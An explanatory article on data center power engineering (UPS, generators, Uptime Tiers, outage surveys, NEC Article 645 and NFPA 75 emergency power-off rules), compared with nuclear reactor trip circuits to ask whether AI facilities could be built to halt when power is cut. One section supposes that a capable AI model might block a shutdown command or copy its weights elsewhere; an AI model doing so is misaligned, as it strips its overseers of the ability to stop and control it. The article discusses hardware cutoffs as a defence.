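# Data center uptime engineering and fail-safe shutdown: could AI computing facilities be built to halt when power is cut?

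## Two opposite answers to a loss of power

A data center is a building full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Its designers aim above all for uptime, the share of time the computers are available, so they try to keep a power failure from ever reaching the computers. Engineers who design nuclear reactors, chemical plants and heavy machinery, by contrast, often want the equipment to stop when the power fails. Many of the newest and largest data centers exist to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and some people who worry about the dangers of AI would like those data centers to shut down in a power failure as well. Whether they could depends on many electrical details and on a prior judgment about whether a running machine or a stopped one is more dangerous.

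### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe system responds to a fault or a loss of power by entering a state its designers consider safe. A fail-operational system keeps working despite the fault or outage. The spring-loaded brake on an elevator is fail-safe because electricity holds it open, and a spring clamps it shut when the power goes out. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational because the aircraft cannot safely stop at cruising height.

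Not everyone uses the words this way. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that publications on automated driving use both terms widely without defining them, and that automotive safety standards mostly do no better. DSI's *Glossary of Reliability Terms*, a vendor's list, defines "fail safe" as the ability to suffer a failure and still bring the mission to a successful end. For an aircraft, that means landing under control, which takes a lot of working equipment. The safe state is therefore not always a stopped one, though it is for the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

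### How a reactor trips

The entry *Scram* in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary defines a scram, or reactor trip, as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods. In Westinghouse pressurized-water reactors, electromagnets hold these neutron-absorbing rods above the core, and the current for the magnets passes through two circuit breakers in series. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* (2009) describes what happens if the pressure in the cooling system climbs too high. Each of four sensor channels compares the pressure with a limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch, and its output voltage drops to zero when the pressure reaches that limit. When two of the four outputs are at zero, current stops flowing through the coils that hold the breakers closed. The breakers open, though either one would be enough, and the electromagnets lose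 power and drop the rods into the core. The shutdown needs no electricity, because the loss of a voltage triggers each step and gravity moves the rods.

Boiling-water reactors drive their rods up from below with stored hydraulic pressure, and there too an interruption of the current releases them.

US regulation makes this kind of behavior a design requirement for nuclear power plants. Criterion 23 in Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a protection system to "fail into a safe state or into a state demonstrated to be acceptable" if it is disconnected, loses electric power or instrument air, or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or extreme cold. The criterion doesn't prescribe a particular circuit, and it allows a different outcome if the designer can justify it. A second training text, the NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), describes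 the protection system of Combustion Engineering, another reactor builder, as "de-energize to actuate", meaning that the reactor trips if the system loses its own power. Designing for loss of input power is sensible because, according to the NRC, it is also the most likely way for the Westinghouse system to fail.

### De-energize-to-trip and energize-to-trip

Process engineers call the reactor's arrangement de-energize-to-trip, meaning that the loss of a continuous signal causes the shutdown. In the alternative, energize-to-trip, the shutdown circuit acts only when it receives a signal, so a dead circuit cannot shut anything down. The signal can also be air pressure or hydraulic force, both of which the international standard IEC 61511 covers with the word "energize", according to the process-safety consultancy Kenexis (2023).

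A cut wire in a de-energize-to-trip circuit stops the plant at once, even if nothing else is wrong. In an energize-to-trip circuit, the same fault has no effect until the plant needs to stop, and then it prevents the shutdown. Engineers call the unnecessary stop a false trip and the missed one a failure on demand. Choosing between the two circuits largely means choosing which of these errors to accept.

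Most safety systems are designed to trip when they lose power, even though this causes some false trips. In IDC's *Energize to Trip* (2009), a newsletter for engineers, the safety specialist Dave Macdonald gives the example of a spring-loaded shutoff valve. If its control wire breaks, the valve snaps shut, which is a nuisance but harms no one. Macdonald prefers this design, called de-energize-to-trip, unless it is impractical or has severe consequences. On an offshore platform, a fire-protection system of this type would release a sudden deluge if a wire broke, which he considers as hazardous as a fire. Aircraft refueling points have so many emergency-stop buttons, on so much exposed cable, that false trips could become constant.

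Engineers who choose energize-to-trip have to restore some of the lost reliability. They can send weak pulses down the line to check that it is intact, and they can add backup batteries. But the power supply is then another component whose failure can prevent the shutdown. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* recommends including it in the calculation of how often the function will fail, and testing the whole circuit more often.

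Reactor designers keep de-energize-to-trip and attack the false trips by making the sensor channels vote. The NRC sets out the reasoning in steps:

- With two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, a single faulty sensor is enough to cause a false trip.
- With three channels and a rule that two must agree, one faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor block one. Testing spoils this, because the technician puts the channel under test into its tripped state, and from then on one more bad reading shuts the reactor down.
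- With four channels and the same rule, the technician can bypass one channel and still have a working two-out-of-three system.

The remaining false trips are worth accepting because it would be much worse if the protection system failed when needed. The NRC gives the system a risk achievement factor, which is roughly how many times higher the estimated risk of core damage would be if the system never worked. The factor is 1,300 for the Surry plant in Virginia and 450 for Sequoyah in Tennessee.

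### Which state is the dangerous one

A data center does the opposite and keeps running when it loses utility power. Batteries take over the load at once, engines start driving generators, and the computers run without interruption. Operators also pay for spare equipment along the power path so that the computers keep running after a second fault. They do this because stopping the computers harms a hospital or bank that depends on them, while running them harms nobody, though US fire and electrical codes also call for a way to cut the power.

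The reactor itself contains a system of this kind. A scram ends the chain reaction, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7 percent of the earlier power if the reactor had been running steadily. Without cooling, that is enough to damage the core. The rules for cooling therefore resemble a data center's specification. In the eCFR, Criterion 34 requires a system to remove this heat, and Criterion 17 requires both onsite and offsite electricity supplies, with two physically independent circuits from the grid. A separate section of Part 50 requires light-water plants to withstand a complete loss of alternating-current power for a specified time. The NRC explains that the cooling pumps in a boiling-water reactor normally run on grid power, and that if the grid fails, other pumps take over, powered by diesel generators or by steam from the core.

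Westinghouse protection cabinets drop the control rods when their circuits lose power, but they start the emergency pumps by energizing relays, so a dead circuit starts no pumps. A circuit that started the pumps on losing power would gain little in a blackout, because the pumps themselves need electricity. The trip breakers combine the two methods. Each has a coil that opens the breaker when its current stops and a backup coil that opens the breaker when current arrives, and either is sufficient, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*. Nuclear engineers and data center engineers both decide function by function, based on whether running or stopping would do the harm.

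### What there is to stop in an AI data center

AI developers do most of their computing on accelerators, chips that carry out very large numbers of multiplications at once. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and a large training run can occupy many thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Hardware breaks often at that scale, so the training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run from which it can resume. A sudden power cut erases the work done since the last checkpoint. Inference is the use of a trained model, to answer questions or operate other software, for example, and a power cut during inference ends any requests in progress. Neither power cut erases the model, because copies of the weights remain in storage.

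Operators ordinarily stop a training run or a deployed model by sending a command to the software that manages it. Some people who study AI risk don't trust this method in the worst cases, because a sufficiently capable model, or an intruder who controls the machines, might block the command or copy the weights elsewhere first. A circuit breaker cuts the electricity without relying on that software. They consider the running system dangerous, so their safe state would be a halt, with the accelerators unpowered, the stored weights intact, and no restart until people on site reset the system. Some legislators have proposed requiring a means of shutdown by law.

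### Losing power and removing power

A facility is fail-safe if a hazard causes its power to be cut, and if a fault in the equipment monitoring for that hazard has the same effect. A hall of accelerators without batteries or generators would stop in a blackout, but that alone doesn't make it fail-safe, because the utility line will most likely still be working when a hazard occurs. Stopping on power loss only ensures that cutting the power halts the machines.

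Among the reactor criteria, Criterion 20 requires the protection system to sense accident conditions and start the shutdown, while Criterion 23 separately governs what happens when that system itself fails. In practice, designers combine the two by treating a broken instrument as a danger signal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes reactor sensors whose failure has the same effect as detecting an unwanted condition.

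In the Westinghouse design, the trip breakers open when the coils that hold them closed lose current. Battery-fed circuits supply those coils, so a dip on the grid does not by itself cut their current. The control rods would still fall if their own supply, which comes from motor-generator sets, failed. In the Combustion Engineering design, the NRC also lists loss of the plant's ordinary alternating current among the events that the low-coolant-flow trip protects against, so sensors can detect the reduced flow after a blackout and shut the reactor down.

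The two properties can therefore occur in any combination:

| Equipment | Stops when the utility line goes dead? | Does a hazard remove its power? |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer without a battery | Yes | No |
| Conventional data center | No | Usually only if a person operates a cutoff |
| Reactor (control rod magnets) | Yes | Yes |
| Data center with backup power and a de-energize-to-trip cutoff | No | Yes |

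Removing the batteries and engines would reduce uptime without protecting against an AI system that misbehaves while the grid is working. A facility could keep them to run through ordinary outages and still be fail-safe, provided that losing a continuous "all clear" signal opened breakers between the backup supply and the accelerators. Deciding what should interrupt that signal may be harder. A reactor designer can set a limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch and buy a sensor to measure the pressure, but nobody has a comparable gauge for detecting when a model has begun to act against its operators.

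## How data centers are built so that computation never stops

Banks, hospitals, online shops and cloud companies depend on data centers around the clock, according to *Power Quality Challenges Data Centers Face Today* (2025), a presentation from IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. Poor-quality power can crash servers, damage hardware and corrupt data.

Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) describe some recent outages in *Annual outage analysis 2026*. All three work for the Uptime Institute, a company that writes the industry's best-known reliability standard and certifies data centers against it. In 2025 a lithium-ion battery overheated while being removed from a South Korean government facility. The resulting fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and the government permanently lost hundreds of terabytes of data. Later that year a mistake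 during cooling maintenance at a CyrusOne data center disrupted trading on the CME derivatives exchange for 11 hours.

An outage can last much longer than the power failure that caused it, because staff have to restart systems, reconcile copies of data and replace whatever broke. Uptime engineers therefore try to prevent even a one-second interruption.

Data center designers don't expect the grid to help much. In *Mission Related*, a set of Uptime Institute slides, Traver defines an outage as the loss of the computing equipment and classes the loss of utility power as an "expected event", like a hot day. Citing 20 years of incident data from more than 1,000 data centers, the Uptime Institute asserts that on-site generation is the only reliable source of power. Many sites still pay for a second utility feed, which makes interruptions rarer, but a regional blackout can take out both feeds.

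### From the utility line to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (large breakers and switches) routes the power to uninterruptible power supplies, or UPSs. The most common type in large data centers converts the incoming alternating current to direct current and back, with a battery between the two conversions. Distribution units pass the output to the racks, where power supplies convert it to the low voltages the electronics need.

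If the utility line goes dead, a typical sequence runs as follows:

- **First 20 milliseconds.** The UPS battery takes over. There is no gap, because the battery is already on the live circuit. Some operators save energy by letting power bypass the converters in normal times, and then the change to battery takes a few milliseconds. Capacitors in the server power supplies bridge that gap.
- **First few seconds.** The servers run on battery while the controls wait. Most grid disturbances end very quickly, and starting the engines for each one would be wasteful.
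- **About 10 seconds to a minute.** Diesel engines start, reach full speed and synchronize with one another. Transfer switches disconnect the dead utility line and connect the generators. The UPSs shift their load over gradually, because a sudden jump could stall the engines.
- **Next several minutes.** Fans and pumps restart, followed by the chillers that make cold water. Chillers can take minutes to recover, and the servers have been producing heat the whole time.
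- **Hours or days.** The generators keep running as long as they have fuel and nothing breaks. When the utility returns, the controls wait until it has been steady for a while and then switch back, with the batteries covering the changeover.

Each store of energy only has to last until the next one is ready. Typical hold-up times at full load are:

| Store of energy | Typical hold-up time |
|---|---|
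| Capacitors in a server's power supply | 10 to 20 milliseconds |
| Flywheel, which some UPSs use instead of a battery | 10 to 30 seconds |
| Battery in the rack | One to several minutes |
| UPS battery | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Diesel in on-site tanks | 24 to 48 hours, longer with deliveries |

A battery lasts longer at partial load. If two complete UPS systems share the server load, each normally runs at half its rating or less, so the batteries can last more than twice the rated time. Some racks for AI accelerators also contain extra capacitors, mainly to smooth the rapid power swings that training causes, and these keep the rack powered for a fraction of a second to a few seconds.

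Some older servers also have a built-in battery that keeps them running after someone cuts power to the room, according to IBM's *Computer room emergency power off*. For the room's cutoff to stop such a server too, the operator has to run a cable from the cutoff to the server's own emergency panel. When the server stops this way, it loses anything held only in working memory.

Most servers in large data centers have two power cords and two power supplies, and either supply can run the whole machine. One cord goes to path A and the other to path B. In normal operation the two supplies share the load, and if path A fails, the supply on path B takes all of it without any switching upstream. To benefit from both paths, a device with a single cord needs a fast electronic switch ahead of it, which can change paths in about a quarter of an alternating-current cycle, or 4 milliseconds in the United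 States.

None of this can wait for a person to act, so the controls need protection too. Siemens' *The quest for 99.999%*, a 2025 brochure for building controls, cites a European standard that requires the controls for backup supplies to keep working when the main supplies fail. Siemens sells pairs of controllers for this purpose. If the first processor fails, the second takes over in about 300 milliseconds, or about 50 in a faster model. The reactor's trip circuit is designed to do the opposite, so that a failed controller stops the plant.

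### N, N+1 and 2N

Engineers write N for the number of units a load needs. If a hall draws 4 megawatts and each generator supplies 2, N is two. With N+1, the operator buys a third generator so that the hall still has enough power when one fails or is being repaired. With 2N, the operator buys four and arranges them as two separate systems, each able to carry the whole hall.

The first spare makes a large difference. Suppose a bigger hall needs four generators and each has a 1 percent chance of failing to start. With exactly four, all of them have to work, and the chance of that is 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent. The hall would then be short of power in roughly one blackout out of 25. With a fifth generator it can tolerate one failure, and the chance of a shortfall drops to about one in 1,000. (This assumes that the generators fail independently. Five engines drawing on one tank of contaminated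 diesel don't.)

N+1 redundancy provides a spare machine but does not necessarily duplicate the wiring between machines. Three generators may all feed one switchboard, and Traver notes that losing a switchboard affects everything downstream of it. A 2N design duplicates the switchboard as well, but the operator pays for twice the needed capacity.

Large operators often want backup capacity without duplicating all their equipment. They can build three systems, each big enough for half the load, and run all three at two-thirds of capacity. If one fails, the other two carry everything at full capacity. This design uses 1.5 times the equipment the load requires, but somebody has to keep the load evenly spread, or the failure of one system will overload another.

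### The four Tiers

Redundancy notation counts equipment, whereas the owner wants to know what will stop the computers. The Uptime Institute's Tier classification grades data centers on that basis, from Tier I to Tier IV. Uptime Institute's *Tier Standard* defines the four classes by their redundant components and distribution paths, and sets out tests to confirm that a site performs as its class requires. The standard does not prescribe particular technologies. Siemens reproduces its main requirements:

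| | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Tier IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Basic capacity | Redundant capacity | Concurrently maintainable | Fault tolerant |
| Capacity components | N | N+1 | N+1 | N after any failure |
| Paths from power source to UPS | 1 | 1 | 1 active, 1 alternate | 2 active at once |
| Paths from UPS to computers | 1 | 1 | 2 active at once | 2 active at once |
| Concurrently maintainable | No | No | Yes | Yes |
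| Fault tolerant | No | No | No | Yes |
| Compartmentalization | No | No | No | Yes |
| Continuous cooling | No | No | No | Yes |

Even a Tier I site, the lowest class, has a UPS, dedicated cooling and an engine generator (Uptime Institute, 2021), so it is meant to keep running through a blackout. It has no spare equipment, and the operator has to shut it down for maintenance. A Tier II site has spare UPS modules, chillers, pumps and generators, but they share a single path, and a failure in that path still stops the computers.

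Tier III data centers are defined by being *concurrently maintainable*, meaning staff can take any component or path out of service for planned work without affecting the computers. Traver's slides extend this to individual valves and electrical panels. The requirement is partly for safety. Matt Stansberry of the Uptime Institute says in DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications* that Tier III spares staff from working on live electrical equipment. The article reports that most data centers are built to this class. But a Tier III site may still have single points of failure, and an unexpected fault or operator error can shut it down.

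*Fault tolerant* means that the computers keep running through any single equipment failure or interruption of a path, along with its consequences. If a switchboard fails, for example, the site has to withstand the loss of everything that the switchboard feeds. The response also has to be automatic, and enough capacity for the full load has to remain afterwards. Two of the requirements in the table follow from this:

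- *Compartmentalization* puts the redundant equipment and paths in physically separate spaces, so that a fire or a burst pipe doesn't reach both.
- *Continuous cooling* keeps heat removal going for the computers and the UPSs while the engines start. Without it, a densely packed hall could overheat with its power supply intact.

Manufacturers rate many generator engines for standby use, with a limit on running hours. According to Traver, such ratings are acceptable only at Tiers I and II, because an engine at Tier III or IV must be able to carry the design load indefinitely.

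An emergency power-off (EPO) is a control that disconnects the computing equipment in a room or zone, and usually its cooling. It can stop even a Tier IV site. The Uptime Institute requires these sites to survive most human errors, but Traver lists EPO activation, even when accidental, as an exception, along with sabotage and some discharges of fire-suppression systems. He doesn't single out the EPO in his slides on Tier III, but warns more generally that an operator's error may disrupt the site. Lower-tier sites have only one path, so they don't protect against EPO activation either.

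The Tier system therefore doesn't rule out a deliberate cutoff, but uptime engineers tend to see the EPO button as a hazard. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure* (2017) mentions people who mistook the button for a door release.

Owners choose a Tier according to what an interruption would cost them, though customers sometimes require a particular one. The Chilean telecommunications company Entel had to certify its data centers to meet its contracts, according to Uptime Institute's *Lessons Learned from the Tier Certification of an Operational Data Center*. Certification of a finished building ends with a "pull the plug" test, in which inspectors watch the site lose utility power. The site passes if the computers keep running without interruption. The Uptime Institute also claims that builders execute more than 85 percent of designs incorrectly, but it has a financial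 interest in that claim because it sells the inspections that find the errors.

### What the nines mean

Operators usually state availability as a percentage of the year. A year has 8,760 hours, so 99.9 percent ("three nines") allows 8.76 hours of downtime, 99.99 percent allows about 53 minutes, and 99.999 percent allows a little over 5 minutes. For a single piece of equipment,

availability = average time between failures ÷ (average time between failures + average repair time)

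An operator can therefore improve the figure either by buying equipment that fails less often or by repairing it faster.

Components in a chain make each other's figures worse. If a transformer and a UPS are each available 99.9 percent of the time and the servers need both, availability is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8 percent, which allows 17.5 hours of downtime a year. Parallel paths have the opposite effect, because the servers stop only when both are down. If two paths are each unavailable 0.1 percent of the time and fail independently, both are down for

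0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of the year

Together, two fairly ordinary paths seem to give the building an availability of 99.9999 percent, or about 32 seconds of downtime a year.

This calculation assumes that the two paths fail independently. Suppose instead that 5 percent of each path's downtime comes from events that disable both at once, such as a fire, a bad software update to the controls or a technician following the wrong procedure. Those events would cause 0.05 × 0.001 of a year, or 26 minutes, of downtime annually. Adding the half-minute or so from independent failures gives about 27 minutes, some 50 times the first estimate. A third path would hardly help if the same events disabled it too. Reducing the shared portion from 5 percent to 1 percent would bring the total below 6 minutes, which is why Tier IV requires physical separation as well as duplicate equipment.

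Averages also don't show how often the computers stop. A site that lost power for one second every month would have an electrical availability of 99.99996 percent, but its servers could crash twelve times a year.

The Uptime Institute no longer attaches such percentages to its Tiers. It removed all references to "expected downtime per year" in 2009, reasoning that how people run a site can matter enormously, however good the design is. The old figures still circulate, and Siemens prints them in the same brochure, from 99.67 percent for Tier I to 99.99 percent for Tier IV. The brochure lists 0.8 hours of downtime a year for Tier IV, about nine times what the "five nines" in its title would allow.

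### What operators report

Real outages give a better idea of how well all this works, although the data are limited. Donnellan and colleagues draw mainly on two surveys, one answered by more than 800 data center operators in the second quarter of 2025 and the other by more than 450 operators and 500 vendors in February and March 2026.

Half of the operators in the 2025 survey had suffered an impactful outage in the previous three years, the lowest share since at least 2020. About one in ten of those outages was serious or severe, equivalent to about one operator in 20. The improvement has been slowing. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that growing complexity is offsetting better engineering. They also point to equipment shortages, which have led some owners to buy second-hand parts or use unproven suppliers.

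Power problems were the leading cause, at 45 percent of the most recent impactful outages, down from 54 percent a year earlier. But only 96 people answered that question. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

The 2026 survey asked more broadly about interruptions to computing services from any cause. Network problems were the most common cause, and power accounted for a little over a fifth.

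Respondents most often attributed power-related outages to UPS failures, followed by transfer switches and generators. Much of the trouble comes from the equipment that is supposed to prevent it, partly because of how outages are classified. The Uptime Institute assumes that a resilient site has its own power, so it doesn't expect a grid failure to be the primary cause. If the grid fails and a transfer switch then sticks, the outage is more likely to be recorded as a switch failure.

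In the 2026 survey, 92 percent of 220 respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages, most often because staff had not followed procedures. In the 2025 survey, 87 percent of 98 respondents thought better management, processes or configuration would have prevented their outage. Such mistakes are hard to confine to one power path, so they are a plausible source of the common-cause failures that invalidate the availability calculation.

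Operators report that outages are expensive. Of 94 respondents, about 57 percent put the cost of their most recent major outage above $100,000, and one in five, or about 19, put it above $1 million. These totals include lost opportunities and damage to reputation, which are difficult to price. A few disasters cost far more, but the largest losses in the 2025 list came from ransomware attacks on Jaguar and the retailer Marks & Spencer, which backup power would not have prevented. Of the ten major outages in that list, three began with a fire or a cooling failure, seven were cyberattacks or software or configuration errors, and none began with a blackout.

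Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of their survey data as "fair/good" and that of their data from public reports as "poor", since the press mostly covers large failures of consumer services. Survey answers are anonymous and vary with the respondent's job. An operator may also not know the full cost of an outage, or may prefer to blame a supplier. The Uptime Institute has better records in a confidential incident database, but outsiders can't check them. It also sells services to the industry it surveys, so its findings that favor more investment in reliability should be treated with some caution.

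The surveys include little data on large AI sites, most of which opened too recently to be covered. Donnellan and colleagues think that inference clearly needs high resiliency, but that the case for training is less settled because training runs already stop and restart whenever components fail. Some large sites were built quickly with relatively little backup, but the more recent trend is toward Tier III. One reason may be that the work lost in a major power or cooling failure can be expensive for a training site, even if no customer notices the failure.

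## Why fire and electrical codes call for a way to cut the power

The backup equipment that keeps a data center running through a blackout also keeps it running during a fire. In an ordinary building, firefighters can open the main breaker and expect the wiring beyond it to have no power. In a data center, opening that breaker may just start the generators, move a transfer switch or bring in the UPS batteries, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* points out. To be sure the room had no power, the crew would have to trace every source on a wiring diagram during the fire.

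Mike Holt, who teaches the US electrical code, makes the same argument in *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* (2006), an article in the electrical trade magazine EC&M. Opening the main breaker protects firefighters with hoses from electrocution in the rest of the building, but the UPS keeps the servers live. The code already required a sign giving the UPS's location, but Holt considers this inadequate because firefighters would still have to enter the room to switch anything off, and a wrong guess could kill someone. He thinks lost computing is the least important concern during a fire.

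Cutting the power also helps put the fire out. A damaged cable that is still live can keep producing heat and sparks, and may relight a fire the crew has just put out. The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) covers this in NFPA 75, its standard for protecting computer rooms. The file of proposals for the standard's 2027 edition, which opens with Greenwald's *Public Input No. 10-NFPA 75-2025* (2025), reproduces much of the current text. According to one advisory annex, extinguishing gas works best with the power off, because an electrical fault could otherwise keep igniting the fire. Another recommends cutting the power before water reaches the equipment, to limit the damage. According to a third, voltage in wet or smoke-stained electronics tends to plate contaminants onto the circuit boards.

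### The Pentagon fire

The usual history of the cutoff begins with a 1959 fire at the Pentagon, in a computer room that an Air Force statistical agency operated. Richard Schlosser, who runs a data center design firm, spent a week in a Massachusetts library tracing the rule's origin in the National Electrical Code (NEC), the NFPA's rules for wiring. He traced it to that fire, according to TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010). The room had no sprinklers, and magnetic tape fed the fire for more than five hours. The fire did $30 million of damage to the building and the computers. Schlosser says that Congress then asked the NFPA for rules on protecting such rooms, and that the NFPA included a kill switch. Tape seems to have sustained the fire, so sprinklers might have done more good than a switch.

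Another published figure for the property damage is $6.9 million, less than a quarter of the one TechTarget quotes. Some people in the industry say IBM recommended the cutoff to the NFPA to protect equipment rather than lives. IBM had a reason to care, since the fire reportedly destroyed three of its mainframes, but their claim seems to rest on recollection, and TechTarget's account doesn't mention the company.

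The later record is consistent with IBM's involvement but doesn't confirm it. The NFPA first published NFPA 75 in 1962, according to *NFPA 75-2024* (2024), an analysis by the product-safety company UL Solutions. The standard's stated purpose today is to protect computing equipment and the areas around it from fire, smoke, corrosion, heat and water. Firefighters, however, have come to see the cutoff as a way to save lives.

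### A bargain over wiring

Article 645 of the NEC, which covers computer rooms, requires a power cutoff only if the owner chooses to use the article's relaxed wiring rules instead of the ordinary ones.

The relaxed rules mainly concern the space under a raised floor, where many data centers run their cables and blow cold air to the servers. The ordinary rules for wiring in a plenum, a space that carries a building's air, are strict because burning cable insulation gives off toxic fumes that the air can spread. Those rules exclude some types of conduit and require installers to fasten the wiring down. Under Article 645, installers can use flexible, liquid-tight conduit and leave it loose, according to the electrical engineer Matthew Danowski in EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*. They can also use cheaper data cables that lack a plenum rating. The looser rules are a large advantage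 for an operator who is always moving servers around.

In return, the room has to meet the conditions in section 645.4. Johnston (2022), in *Requirements for Dedicated IT Rooms*, lists six of them:

- The room has a means of disconnecting the power that complies with section 645.10.
- It has a separate heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) system.
- Its computing and communications equipment is "listed", meaning that a testing organization has certified it.
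- Only the people who operate and maintain the equipment have access.
- Fire-rated construction separates it from the rest of the building.
- It contains only the wiring and equipment that belong to its operation.

Danowski describes the cutoff as a trade-off for the flexible wiring. The loose cables add to the fire risk, and the cutoff compensates by letting qualified people disconnect the room quickly.

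An owner can decline these terms. Holt advises owners who do so to follow the rest of the code and not call the space an IT room. When Shujinko, in *EPO Requirement for UPS Rooms*, asked an electricians' forum about emergency power-off (EPO) buttons, one reply called the requirement an "urban legend" unless the owner chooses Article 645. Another claimed that no good designer now thinks the relaxed wiring is worth the liability of an EPO. Both replies are opinions posted under pseudonyms, though the first agrees with the published guides.

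Owners of new AI halls may have even less to gain from Article 645, because permission to leave cables loose under the floor helps little where the cables run overhead and the floor carries no air. Lee Kaiser of ORR Protection Systems, a fire-protection contractor, notes in the 2027 proposals that the pipes for liquid-cooled servers usually run overhead. Greenwald, a fire protection engineer at Sandia National Laboratories who works with supercomputers, asks the NFPA for more guidance on open cable trays above the racks.

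The NFPA reorganized the NEC for its 2026 edition and moved many sections. In a proposal to update NFPA 75 to match the new numbering, Stanley Kaufman of CableSafe appears to place the six conditions in 645.5 instead of 645.4. He still calls Article 645 permissive, meaning that a data center that meets all six conditions may opt out and follow the ordinary rules. He does not discuss the cutoff, so his proposal does not show whether the wording of 645.10 has changed. The section numbers here are from earlier editions.

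### What the cutoff has to disconnect

Section 645.10 requires an approved way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room, or in designated zones within it. It also requires a similar way to disconnect the room's own HVAC systems and close the fire and smoke dampers. "Approved" means acceptable to the authority having jurisdiction, usually a local building or fire official.

Section 645.10(A) covers the usual solution, a remote control such as a red button, which operates breakers elsewhere. When Holt wrote in 2006, the control had to be at the principal exit doors. The later text lets the official choose the location, provided that authorized staff and emergency responders can readily reach the control in a fire. NFPA 75 has parallel provisions. The owner has to group and label the controls for the computers and the cooling, though one control may operate both. If the owner divides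 the room into zones, each zone needs an approved way of confining fire and smoke. The owner may also protect the controls against accidental operation.

A separate section, 645.11, covers the UPS. If the UPS is in the computer room, the cutoff has to disconnect its supply and output circuits, and also disconnect the battery from its load. Otherwise the UPS would keep the servers running.

The section exempts power sources of 750 volt-amperes or less that come from a UPS or from batteries built into electronic equipment. That is roughly enough for one modest server, so firefighters could still find a few live devices after someone presses the button. The exemption wouldn't cover the backup for a typical AI rack, because a battery unit that carries a 50-kilowatt rack is more than 60 times the limit.

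Section 645.11 covers only a UPS inside the computer room, and many large sites have theirs elsewhere. The general rule in 645.10 still applies to the servers, so the cutoff has to open the circuits that come from the other room. Charles Macaulay of Microsoft proposes making this explicit in NFPA 75 by extending its UPS provision to units in separate spaces. He also proposes that the cutoff disconnect the UPS from its load, whereas the current text refers to the battery.

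The section on rack-mounted batteries in Macaulay's draft contains only the word "Reserved." That gap could matter in an AI hall, because rack batteries need their own connection to the cutoff, as do the built-in batteries in some older servers. Without that connection, someone has to disconnect them one by one.

A sudden power cut can also be dangerous, so the NEC exempts installations that qualify under Article 685 from the requirements of 645.10. Article 685 covers "integrated electrical systems", in which equipment has to shut down in a set order to avoid injuring people or wrecking machinery. Consulting-Specifying Engineer gives nuclear power plants and paper mills as examples. For an installation to qualify, its owner has to provide safeguards that the local official accepts and ensure that only qualified people service the equipment.

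### How owners won the right to omit the button

Data center managers opposed the button for years, and some very large companies pressured the NFPA without success. In 2007, members of the Uptime Institute and of AFCOM, an association for data center managers, instead researched the rule's history and traveled the country to talk to members of the NFPA's code panels.

They also offered firefighters alternatives. An owner could keep a trained supervisor on duty around the clock to meet the crew and shut the room down, or move the button to a locked room accessible to authorized people. Schlosser told TechTarget that giving up the switch at the door was "a big deal" for firefighters, who saw the change as a step backward for safety. The NFPA nonetheless included the proposal in the 2011 NEC after the last chance to object passed in June 2010. The code becomes law only when a state or locality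 adopts it, so TechTarget expected most data centers to wait until 2013 or 2014.

The result is section 645.10(B). It allows a "critical operations data system" to do without the remote control if it meets five conditions:

1. The owner has an approved procedure for removing power and stopping air movement in the room or zone, and keeps it up to date.
2. Qualified people are continuously available to advise emergency responders and show them how to disconnect the power.
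3. The room has smoke detection.
4. It has an approved fire suppression system suited to the purpose.
5. The cables under the raised floor, apart from branch circuits and power cords, comply with specified wiring rules.

The room must still have some means of disconnecting the power, but staff can walk to the breakers and open them. None of the five conditions sets a time limit.

The code defines a critical operations data system as one that has to run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. Almost any company that sells computing could claim business continuity. Danowski advises owners to give most weight to public safety and emergency management, and he notes that the local official should approve the classification. NFPA 75 lists nearly the same five conditions without limiting them to critical systems.

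Article 708 of the NEC uses almost the same definition for the opposite purpose. It sets requirements for critical operations *power* systems, which supply vital facilities such as those that protect national security or public health. It applies if a government body classifies the facility this way, or if the facility's own engineering documents establish the need. The 2008 text of NFPA's *Article 708 Critical Operations Power Systems (COPS)* requires a backup source that can run the critical areas at full load for at least 72 hours. Power must switch to the backup automatically, the main supply cables need an hour's protection from fire, and only qualified people may have access to the circuits.

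Danowski finds nothing in the code that requires a critical operations data system to comply with Article 708. An owner can therefore argue that the computers are too important to have a power-off button, yet not have to guarantee 72 hours of backup power.

### What happens when the gas is released

Many computer rooms have a gas suppression system, which floods the room with gas to put out a fire without wetting the equipment. NFPA 75 requires power to all electronic equipment to be shut off when the gas is released, "unless the risk considerations outlined in Chapter 4 indicate the need for continuous power."

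This is the nearest thing in a conventional data center to a reactor trip. Smoke detectors sense the hazard, and the release of the gas disconnects the computers without anyone pressing a button. An annex to the standard warns against acting on one detector and recommends confirming the smoke in some other way before releasing gas, much as a reactor trips only when two channels detect a problem. In a room with up to 30 air changes an hour, the early-warning alarm should sound when smoke blocks no more than 0.2 percent of the light per foot, but the gas should be released only when smoke blocks more than 2.5 percent.

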